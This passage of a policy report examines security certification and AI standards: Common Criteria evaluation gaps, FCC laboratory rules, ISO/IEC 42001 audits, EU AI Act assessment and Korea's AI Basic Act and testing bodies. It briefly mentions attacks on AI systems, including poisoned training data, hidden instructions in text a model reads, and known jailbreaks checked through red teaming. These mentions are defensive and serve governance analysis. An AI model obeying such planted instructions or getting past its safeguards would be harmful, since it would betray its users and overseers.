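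Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether closer scrutiny is associated with better security. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two measures are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation between a product's assurance level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between assurance level and the vulnerabilities' average severity was −0.28. For the individual requirement on vulnerability assessment, the correlation with severity was −0.34.

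Products that underwent more demanding evaluations had about as many known flaws as other evaluated products, but the flaws were somewhat less serious. It is uncertain whether the evaluations were the reason, because vendors choose the evaluation level, and the products they submit for the highest levels may be simpler or come from more careful companies.

A certificate's value also depends on what the vendor put in the security target. The evaluation of one certified network camera treated its network interface as always trusted because attackers supposedly had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the interface an attacker would be most likely to try. Janovsky and colleagues also cite an analysis of a version of Windows certified at EAL4, whose evaluation assumed that users were well managed and had no hostile intentions.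 Neither certificate was false, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell what the evaluation left out.

### ROCA and the problem of shared parts

In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with its certified security chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a common encryption method whose security depends on two secret prime numbers. The primes it chose followed a pattern, which let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public key. The chips had passed their evaluations, even though anyone who knew the pattern could recognise an affected public key from its statistical properties.

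Estonia's national identity cards, which Estonians could use to vote online, contained one of these chips. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian organisation's incident report went to every EU member state. It named two affected smartcard products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before municipal elections.

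Certification records would not have led directly from the Austrian report to Estonia's cards, although a smartcard's certificate normally refers to the certificate for the chip inside it. Janovsky and colleagues traced the two products in the report to two chip certificates and found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. Estonia's was not among them, because its cards used a different chip with the same faulty library. To find it, an expert would have had to realise that the library was the common element and trace the references again from every chip that contained it. The *sec-certs* software links 16 certificates directly to the flaw and finds another 119 that refer to them, though a reference doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable.

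One flawed component can undermine the certificates of many products, and the owners of those products may not know they depend on it. A flaw in a frontier model would similarly spread to the products that companies build on that model.

Certified parts can also be combined into an insecure product. The Athena IDProtect smartcard was certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, but in 2019 researchers showed that its signing operation leaked information through small differences in timing. The card relied on a separately certified library that had both secure and fast versions of its functions. According to the library's security target, the fast versions had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. The card's developers probably used the fast versions by mistake.

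### Trouble with the assessors

Vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. Janovsky and colleagues call this a conflict of interest that gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. They add that earlier researchers cited it as one reason NIST was moving away from relying on independent laboratories. Their study did not measure how lenient laboratories are, so the size of the problem is unknown. Outsiders would struggle to measure it because laboratories often keep their methods, tools and results confidential. The same laboratory usually handles a product's re-evaluations, so a second laboratory can seldom catch a mistake.

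American regulators have worried more about who owns the laboratories. In May 2025, the FCC barred any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body from its equipment programme if a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs it. These entities include companies on several US national security lists, and a 10% stake is enough to count as ownership, according to Kharon. The rule (FCC, 2025) also requires all three kinds of body to report any owner with a stake of 5% or more. By September, the FCC had acted against four firms seeking recognition, as Friedman (2025) reported in *FCC takes action to ban testing labs over national security risks*.

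The FCC based its order on the potential of such owners to undermine the programme, not on a finding that their laboratories had falsified tests. It evidently did not think accreditation resolved concerns about foreign control, and it applied the new rule to the accreditation bodies as well.

In April 2026, the commission went further and voted to stop recognising laboratories in any country without a mutual recognition or trade agreement with the United States, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Adopts Rules Prohibiting the Use of Testing Labs in Non-MRA Countries*. A competent laboratory can therefore lose its recognition because of its location. The same decision gives a faster review to products tested in the US or in a country with such an agreement (FCC, 2026).

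The same concerns led the FCC to pause the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for internet-connected consumer devices. The FCC chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, as lead administrator in December 2024, according to *FCC Announces Administrators for IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* (2024). UL's tasks included recommending the label's technical requirements. Six months later, the FCC's chairman ordered an investigation into UL's ties to China because the company had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in the country, according to Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026).

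CTIA Certification, an arm of the wireless association that administers PTCRB, gave up its role as a label administrator in August 2025. UL resigned as lead administrator on 19 December, writing that it had delivered many of the foundations and citing unspecified "other considerations" (MeriTalk, *UL Solutions Withdraws as Lead Administrator for FCC's Cyber Trust Mark Program*). The FCC began looking for a replacement in January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*, 2026). By then, the programme had been paused for about seven months because of concerns about its administrator, not a dispute over what a secure device should do. It had given one company the central role, and nobody else was ready to take over when the government stopped trusting that company.

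### The case for certification

Hawes describes the purpose of FIPS 140 as giving federal buyers a baseline level of trust in a vendor's encryption, and defenders of certification don't claim that certified products are free of flaws. By that standard, a list of vulnerabilities in certified products is a weak objection, because uncertified products might have more or worse ones. The link between stricter evaluation and less severe vulnerabilities supports the defenders' case but doesn't prove it. A baseline also spares each buyer from examining the encryption in every product, which few could do.

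Certification also produces documents that would not otherwise exist, and security researchers have made good use of them. The team that found the flaw in the Athena card traced it to the library's fast functions by reading certification documents. Another team wanted to attack the chip in Google's Titan security key, which was hard to study directly. They used public certification reports to identify smartcards with similar chips, developed the attack on one of those cards, and then showed that it worked on the Titan key. Their search for all the similar certified products took between half a day and a day, and the *sec-certs* software did the same search in 15 minutes.

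NIST is automating part of the review process to reduce delays. Celi, Calis and colleagues concede in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. Reviewers used to go through hundreds of pages that they couldn't search electronically. In the new system, laboratories submit test evidence in a structured format through a standard protocol, so software can do part of the checking. The programme already has a server for testing individual encryption algorithms, and vendors can try a demonstration version for free before the official test. Lawlor described the wider system as a pilot in late 2025, so automation can't explain most of the earlier fall in the backlog. But the delays come largely from a shortage of reviewers and a reliance on paperwork, both of which can be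 fixed.

The complaint about scope is harder to answer. A baseline means little if the vendor can leave the most exposed part of the product out of the evaluation, and a faster review of the same security target wouldn't change that. Protection profiles help when a buyer or regulator insists on one that covers the likely attacks. The documents are also less useful because the parts an outsider would need to check a laboratory's judgement, such as its test results and its reasons for dismissing a vulnerability, are often secret. The defenders also don't address the fact that the vendor pays the laboratory.

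Automated testing works well for encryption algorithms because a given input has one correct output, and a computer can check thousands of them. But these checks can miss flaws that an adversary may exploit. For example, the keys from Infineon's library encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so they would have passed a test of whether they worked.

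## What do standards bodies offer for AI today?

A certificate shows only that written requirements have been met, so its value for frontier AI depends on what standards bodies have written. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. CEN and CENELEC run another, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. ETSI, the ITU and the engineers' association IEEE also publish AI documents. Most of this work concerns how a company should organise itself or plan its tests, and none of it sets a limit on what a model may be able to do.

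### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to an article from the think tank CEPA. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM advertise certificates, some of which cover only parts of the company's AI operations. OpenAI has a certificate even though standards experts told Roberts and Ziosi that it was largely absent from the committees.

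Private certification bodies carry out the audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, such as what their auditors must know about AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, which was the only one the earliest 42001 auditors had. In January 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) became the first certifier accredited under the UK accreditation service's 42001 scheme. Accreditation isn't compulsory, so buyers still have to check whether the body that issued a certificate is accredited.

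CEPA calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark because it gives corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. CEPA warns in the same article that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

### One audit, from scope to signature

A frontier developer seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its chatbot first defines the scope, meaning the products, teams and sites that its management system covers. It could include the staff who run the public service and leave out the researchers who train unreleased models. Someone who sees only a logo on the developer's website would have to read the certificate to learn the scope.

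The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor mostly reads documents from the developer: its AI policy, its method for assessing risks, its assessments of how its systems affect people and society, internal audit reports, minutes of management reviews and a "statement of applicability". This statement records which of the 38 controls in an annex to 42001 the developer applies, and why it leaves out any it doesn't apply.

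In the second stage, the auditor checks a sample of records to see whether staff do what the documents describe. If the developer runs twelve AI systems, the auditor might pick three and ask who approved each release, whether the impact assessment was done before the release, where the test records are, and what happened after the last serious complaint. The auditor also interviews engineers and managers to see whether they know the procedures.

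The auditor then writes up any failures. One late impact assessment would probably be a minor nonconformity, but never having done one would be a major nonconformity, which the developer would have to correct before certification. The auditor signs a report recommending whether to certify the developer, and a colleague who took no part in the audit decides. If the answer is yes, the certification body issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

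One of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 covers testing and requires the developer to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, including the criteria, but it doesn't prescribe a test. If the developer's own procedure calls for a biological-weapons evaluation before each release, the auditor can ask for the latest report and check that the right manager reviewed it. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the evaluation or judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. If the procedure doesn't mention such an evaluation, a good auditor might challenge the risk assessment behind it, but the standard sets no minimum. A frontier developer can therefore hold the certificate without anyone having tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

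Examining the organisation is still worthwhile. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that a one-time inspection of an AI system is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. How the developer deals with unexpected behaviour then matters as much as the inspection, so they want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation. The four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in more assessment, but their argument applies well to frontier models.

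### Test methods from SC 42

SC 42 also works on testing, and its main document so far is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing that ISO and IEC published on 3 November 2025. Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) proposed it, and ETRI's Jeon Jong-hong edited it with Stuart Reid, a software-testing specialist, in a group drawn from the AI and software-testing committees. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for work that isn't ready to become a full international standard.

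The document adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. It adds two levels of testing. Data quality testing examines the training data for errors, gaps and bias, and model testing examines whether the trained model performs acceptably in its intended use. Testers rank the risks first and put most effort into the largest. For a model that screens loan applications, they might check:

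- whether the training data underrepresents some groups of applicants
- whether the model treats men and women unfairly (bias testing)
- whether inputs designed to deceive the model produce wrong decisions (adversarial testing)
- whether accuracy falls as the economy changes (drift testing)

A certificate based on TS 42119-2 would show that the testers had followed a recognised process. The document is a general foundation for later standards, so it is more like a guide to planning tests than like 3GPP's radio tests, which specify exact settings and limits. ETRI presents it as supplying the verification methods that Korea's AI law and the EU AI Act require. That overstates its role in the EU, because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a provider complies with the Act, and TS 42119-2 isn't one.

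Model testing in TS 42119-2 checks whether a model is good enough at its intended job. A frontier capability evaluation, such as one for hacking or weapons knowledge, tests for abilities that the developer may never have intended, and a high score is a cause for concern.

A planned companion, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is closer to frontier practice. It will define terms, procedures and methods for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Jeon is editing this one too. Work began in March 2025, with a target date of December 2027. Another part, 42119-8, will cover the quality and safety of systems that generate text, including the use of benchmarks, and ETRI plans a further part on AI benchmarks. The red-teaming standard could give safeguard evaluations a common vocabulary and procedure, but someone would still have to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable.

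### Security, ethics and networks

ETSI's baseline security standard deals with attacks on AI systems. ETSI published it in 2025 as TS 104 223, building on a British government code of practice, and has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to the end of its life. Developers have to consider threats such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions in the text a model reads. They also have to know what components they depend on, test security before release and monitor the system afterwards.

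ETSI doesn't certify products. If another body certified a model against EN 304 223, the certificate would show that the developer had taken sensible steps to protect the model from attackers. This matters for frontier safety because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. But a model that is very good at breaking into other people's networks could still comply, because the requirements protect the AI system rather than the people it might be used against.

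IEEE's AI standards concentrate on ethics. IEEE 7001, for example, defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, so that an assessor can determine which level an autonomous system reaches. IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Each certificate covers a particular AI system, so it is more specific than a 42001 certificate, but the criteria do not cover dangerous capabilities.

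The ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, has worked mainly on AI inside telecom networks. Its 2019 Recommendation Y.3172 describes an architecture for adding machine learning to 5G and later networks. An operator can use it to decide where in the network to collect data and run a model. It has no requirements that a general-purpose chatbot could be tested against.

### How the EU assesses high-risk systems

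The EU's AI Act gives some AI standards legal weight. It requires conformity assessment only for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and biometric identification, unless the system plays only a minor part and poses no significant risk. The second covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside assessment.

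Jacobs and colleagues mapped which procedure applies to which system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed some of the rules and postponed the dates:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
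| Other listed uses, such as hiring or education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on the product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Under internal control, the company that makes a hiring tool checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and declares that the tool conforms, with no outside party involved. The EU accepts the same kind of first-party declaration for most phones, but a biased hiring tool is harder to detect than a phone that transmits too strongly.

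A notified body assesses the quality management system, examines the technical documentation and can test the AI system. It then keeps the provider under surveillance, running further tests and checking how the provider monitors the system in use. By contrast, Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control requires the provider to assess its quality management system only once. Under either procedure, a substantial modification to the system triggers a new assessment.

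### The standards arrive late

Harmonised standards are supposed to explain to providers what the EU AI Act's broad requirements mean in practice. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that it requests these standards from a European standards body and reviews them before listing them in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that they missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. The Digital Omnibus gives these delays as one reason for postponing the rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. National authorities and assessment arrangements were also late.

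The first of the standards is EN 18286, which specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. The European Parliament's researchers found that the other standards were still in development in October.

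CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a fundamental step towards compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 is already a management standard for AI, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission wanted one focused on complying with the Act. For example, BSI's webinar slides (2026) note that the Act requires providers to have a strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, which neither 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 covers. BSI gains if companies buy certification to both AI standards, but CEPA also concludes that the two are not interchangeable and expects companies to adopt both. A 42001 certificate on its own carries no presumption of conformity with the Act.

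EN 18286 doesn't yet allow providers of biometric systems to assess their own systems. To avoid a notified body, a provider must apply harmonised standards for the requirements on the system itself, such as accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management, a separate obligation. Unless the missing standards or the Commission's substitute specifications arrive by December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system that the rule covers will need a notified body. The delay thus leads to more outside assessment in this one area, by assessors who have to judge accuracy or robustness without an agreed European standard.

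If a provider lawfully puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed, after an inquiry into how the Commission reviews them and who takes part in writing them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These choices affect the public because whoever drafts a standard decides how to turn a requirement, such as one about discrimination, into something an engineer can check.

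### What the assessors must be able to do

A notified body must show that it is competent and impartial, preferably through accreditation. The AI Act's text doesn't settle which accreditation standard a notified body should meet, so the European association of accreditation bodies has recommended one for each procedure, though its recommendations aren't binding.

For the Act's own notified-body procedure, the association recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the assessor has to examine the system's technical documentation as well as the provider's management. Where a product law allows a procedure based on quality assurance alone, the association often recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management-system certifiers, but adds that auditors must know enough about the product to make professional judgements about it. Jacobs and colleagues consider both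 recommendations adequate. They also looked at three cases that call for an inspection body, which wouldn't be competent to assess a quality management system, and found that none leaves a high-risk system without a proper assessment.

They see the main weaknesses in the procedures these assessors follow. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws were written without AI in mind. Adding AI to a simple product may make it much more dangerous without changing its legal category. The Digital Omnibus kept this rule for deciding which AI counts as high-risk.

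Software that guides decisions which could cause a patient's death belongs to the highest risk class of medical devices. But if it is custom-made, the manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessment unless the device is implantable. Without that requirement, an AI safety component in the device isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably didn't intend this and call for an urgent correction.

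They also objected that an assessor could examine a product without examining the organisation behind it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have required an assessment of the quality management system but dropped the separate checks on technical documentation. For products assessed through quality assurance alone, the assessor would no longer have had to test or inspect the AI system. The law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 instead requires a notified body assessing AI in a regulated product to examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation, with tests where necessary and surveillance afterwards.

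That combination is the closest current law comes to what Jacobs and colleagues want for systems that change or behave unpredictably. A manufacturer can still skip the notified body if the law on its product lets it rely on harmonised standards instead, and if it also applies standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

The Digital Omnibus also adds a list of codes that classifies AI systems by product, by biometric use and by underlying technology. A notified body's designation must state which of these categories it is competent to assess. Existing notified bodies for regulated products may assess AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, provided they have already met some of its requirements, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

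Even a complete assessment doesn't protect a provider from liability if the product turns out to be defective.

This route doesn't cover frontier models themselves. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any harmonised standards for them. A frontier developer comes under the high-risk rules if it builds a high-risk system on its own model. If that system needs an outside assessment before sale and isn't part of a regulated product, the EU's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but must have a notified body do the work on the Commission's behalf. In practice, this mostly applies to biometric systems. The developer pays the notified body directly, much as vendors pay their laboratories under Common Criteria, but the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The assessment would show whether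 the biometric system met the Act's requirements, most of which don't concern whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

### What is certified and what is missing

| Object | Main documents | What conformity shows | What none of these standards settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | The company has the required processes and follows them | Whether its risk decisions are good enough for frontier models |
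| Process | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2; red teaming to follow in 42119-7 | Testers planned and carried out tests in a recognised way | How much effort testers must make to bring out a model's abilities |
| Product | EU AI Act procedures, IEEE CertifAIEd | A system meets requirements for its intended use | What the model inside it could do in other uses |
| Model | ETSI EN 304 223, for security only | The developer protects the model against attack | Which dangerous capabilities are too high, and how much attack the safeguards must withstand |

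## What do Korea's AI framework act and its testing bodies do?

Korea has an AI law in force, a telecom standards body that also certifies AI, and a government institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities, so it is a good place to look for a telecom-style system that covers frontier models. But the three are only loosely connected. The law mostly relies on companies to check themselves, certification is voluntary, and the institute has no guaranteed right to test a model before its release.

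The Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, also known as the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The day before, the president signed its enforcement decree, which sets the detailed thresholds and procedures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Much of the act promotes the industry, with articles on training data, start-ups and data centres. The main duties of companies are in Articles 31 to 36 of the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

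### Three kinds of AI and their duties

The act regulates companies that develop AI or build services on it, and puts no duties on the people who use those services. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Korean law firm, describes three categories of AI. A company can fall into several at once.

| Category | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Systems that produce content such as images and video | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI; label the output |
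| High-impact AI | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in listed areas such as hiring and lending | Tell users in advance; manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people oversee the system and keep records |
| High-performance AI | Very large models at the cutting edge | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a risk-management system; report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT |

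The act classifies AI as high-impact based on where a company uses it. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and loans, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government may add others by decree. Cyberattacks and weapons aren't on the list, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-impact merely because it could help somebody break into a network.

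A bank that builds a loan-screening tool on a general-purpose AI model itself becomes the developer of a high-impact system, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on the duties of high-impact providers. The bank must plan for risks, work out how to explain a refusal, set up protection for applicants, put named people in charge of oversight and keep evidence of these measures for five years. It must also publish the main points of the measures, apart from trade secrets.

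If the bank instead buys a finished tool whose developer has taken the first three of those measures, and doesn't substantially change what the tool does, then under the decree the bank counts as having taken them too. It must still arrange human oversight and keep records. The bank may ask the developer for the documents it needs, and the developer must try to cooperate.

Nobody outside the bank has to approve any of this before the tool goes into use. The bank decides for itself whether the tool is high-impact and, if unsure, may ask the ministry to confirm. Korean phones, by contrast, need government certification before the manufacturer can apply the KC mark.

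### Which models the safety article covers

Article 32, on high-performance AI, comes closest to frontier safety. Accounts differ on which models it covers. In Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), which draws on a draft, using at least 10^26 operations in training is enough by itself. In Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree, a model that meets this threshold must also apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

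The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, names the same three criteria, though it introduces them with "such as". The law firm Baker Botts had already found risk-based criteria alongside the computation figure in a draft of the ministry's safety notice. On this evidence, a model has to meet all three criteria, so reaching 10^26 operations is necessary but not sufficient.

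An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and the threshold of 10^26 counts every operation used in training. Some accounts give it as a number per second, which would measure a computer's speed instead. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The ministry chose the figure with American practice in mind, and it is ten times the European threshold.

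Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that the threshold misses many important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

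Article 32 covers only models that meet all three conditions, so a model below the threshold is exempt however capable it is. Its developer would still have to give Korean users a notice and labels, because the model is generative AI, but wouldn't have to report its safety work to the ministry. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold could still argue that Article 32 didn't apply because the technology was no longer cutting-edge or its effects on fundamental rights were limited.

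Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the models' training computation have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on them could misjudge whether a model meets the threshold, so it needs the developer's own figure. He still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is a stronger reason to monitor who has large amounts of it than to use one model's training total to decide whether that model needs safety checks.

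### What a covered developer must do

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and accepts that the model meets the other two conditions. Under Article 32, the developer must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for managing those risks, and send the results to the minister.

The ministry has published guidelines on how to do this. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, they explain how to determine whether a system is covered and who is responsible for it. They also cover how to monitor systems continuously, handle safety incidents and submit results. They are a reference document that the ministry may revise as the technology changes. Baker Botts reports that the draft safety notice set deadlines, the first of them three months after confirmation.

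Neither Shin & Kim's summary nor Digital Policy Alert's description mentions a prescribed capability test, a minimum amount of elicitation or a limit on the model's capabilities. A developer could test its model on hacking tasks for two days or two months and report the results either way. Article 32 largely leaves two of the three jobs in governing an evaluation, writing the tests and running them, to the developer. The ministry has to do the third, judging the results, without an agreed scale. It is as if the Korean radio agency had asked phone makers to manage the risk of interference and report back, without setting limits in milliwatts.

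A duty to report still goes further than most of the voluntary standards. A developer that has to describe its risk assessment to a ministry has a reason to do one, and the ministry can compare different developers' reports. The comparison is more useful if the developers report the same things.

### Small fines, for later

The act's fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000 at the exchange rate the International Trade Administration uses. A company can be fined for failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, or for failing to appoint a required representative in Korea. If it omits required labels or breaches the high-impact duties, it first receives a corrective order and can then be fined if it disobeys.

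A foreign provider without a Korean office must appoint a representative in Korea if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million Korean users a day. The fines are trivial for a large company. For one that just meets the 1 trillion won threshold, the maximum is 0.003% of annual revenue. The representative matters more for frontier safety than the fine does, because it gives the ministry someone in Korea to contact about a foreign developer's Article 32 report.

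An order may have more effect than a fine. The International Trade Administration mentions both corrective and suspension orders, and a developer would lose far more from suspending a popular service than from paying 30 million won.

The ministry has deferred investigations, corrective orders and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or a violation of human rights. In the meantime, a help desk at the Korea Software Industry Association answers companies' questions. The delay gives small firms time to learn the rules, but the first year will provide little evidence of whether the act can make an unwilling company comply.

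### How the act supports certification

Article 14 of the act covers the standardisation of AI technology, and Article 30 supports the verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness, though certification remains voluntary. The ministry can also publish detailed measures for high-impact AI and recommend that companies follow them.

A certificate doesn't give a company the legal advantage that a harmonised standard does in the EU. Article 34, which sets out the high-impact duties, treats a company as compliant if it has already taken equivalent measures under certain other laws, but it gives no similar credit for a certificate. A certified lender would still have to show the ministry that it had met these duties, though the certificate would presumably make that easier.

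Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* dates the high-impact guideline to the day the act took effect. Under the guideline, which isn't binding, providers above a certain size should make sure that their checks are objective. They can use either an internal unit that is independent enough or an outside body that verifies or certifies the system, so a company that trusts its own unit never needs an outside certifier.

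Government purchasing may be a stronger incentive. Public agencies must give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed for their effect on fundamental rights. An amendment in force since July 2026 added another preference. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a new procedure for confirming which AI products and services get priority in public procurement. The government approved the revised enforcement decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

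Mobile operators made phone certification matter by refusing uncertified phones, and a government that buys a lot of AI could do something similar. But it would have to ask for evidence about dangerous capabilities, because an assessment of effects on fundamental rights is more likely to show that a hiring tool discriminates than that the model inside it can write an exploit.

### What TTA examines

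TTA, Korea's telecom standards body, is the obvious candidate to apply the telecom model to AI because it also runs test laboratories and issues certificates. It has published a guidebook for developing trustworthy AI systems, with 67 verification items. It also issues a voluntary certificate called CAT (Certification of AI Trustworthiness) and tests the security of AI models.

The guidebook has gained semi-official standing. The ministry used it as one of three main references for the high-impact guideline, along with the EU AI Act and NIST's AI risk-management framework. It explains that TTA knows the abilities of Korean companies and that the guidebook turns the government's ethical principles into steps for developers. The guideline matches questions from the guidebook to each duty in Article 34:

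| Duty for high-impact AI | Examples of what the guidebook asks |
|---|---|
| Manage risks | Has the developer analysed the risks over the system's whole life? Has it set rules for governing AI and organised staff to apply them? |
| Explain results | Does it record where its data came from? Does it provide a clear specification of the model? |
| Protect users | Has it identified the situations in which somebody could attack the model, and prepared defences? |
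| Have people oversee the system | Does the system have a safe mode, and does it alert the operator when something goes wrong? |
| Keep records | Can the developer trace the system's behaviour and the history of changes to it? |

All of these questions are about whether the developer has done something. A developer with a crude keyword filter and one with several well-tested layers of protection could both answer yes to the question about defences against attacks on the model. A good examiner would notice the difference and might press the first developer to improve, but the question doesn't specify how many attacks the defences must stop. By contrast, a laboratory testing a 5G phone's power has almost no room for judgement about what counts as a pass.

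TTA has certified both a language model for the telecom operator KT and the AI governance of Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul. The relevant questions for a language model are about things such as its data sources, specification, tests and defences, while those for a provincial government are about its rules and how it organises its staff. The province's certificate is therefore closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a product certificate.

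KT's certificate at least concerns a particular model. But the questions the ministry has taken from the guidebook don't cover how much a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a company's network. A developer could satisfy all of them and still have a model that was dangerously good at helping with either.

The guideline is more specific about testing when a company uses an openly released model. It recommends checking the model card and the developer community for known jailbreaks, then concentrating on red teaming and on how the model responds to different inputs. If problems appear, the company can add filters, change the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or train the model further. The guideline assumes that the company will struggle to understand the model's internal workings, which is fair, but anyone who downloads an open model has its weights (the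 numbers set by training) and can run tests that outsiders can't run on a closed model.

Because TTA has several roles, its engineers know what a laboratory can measure and can avoid writing requirements that nobody can test. PTCRB uses formal conditions to guard against that mistake. But no separate institution is in a position to notice omissions in TTA's guidebook. For phones, separate organizations mostly handle the writing, testing and certifying.

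### What the AI Safety Institute tests

Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened in November 2024 as an affiliate of the state research institute ETRI. Its evaluators run models themselves to check whether the models can help with hacking, whether they give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around their safeguards.

There are very few of these evaluators. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reported for ZDNet Korea on figures that the ministry and the institute had given to Lee Jeong-heon, a legislator in the Democratic Party. The evaluation office had seven people in September 2026. One worked on law and norms, which left six to test models. Lee's office also provided figures for other countries' institutes, and the British staff numbers come from the UK institute itself:

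| | Staff | Planned staff | Budget in won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | over 80 billion |
| United Kingdom | about 200, over 100 of them technical | – | about 121.6 billion |

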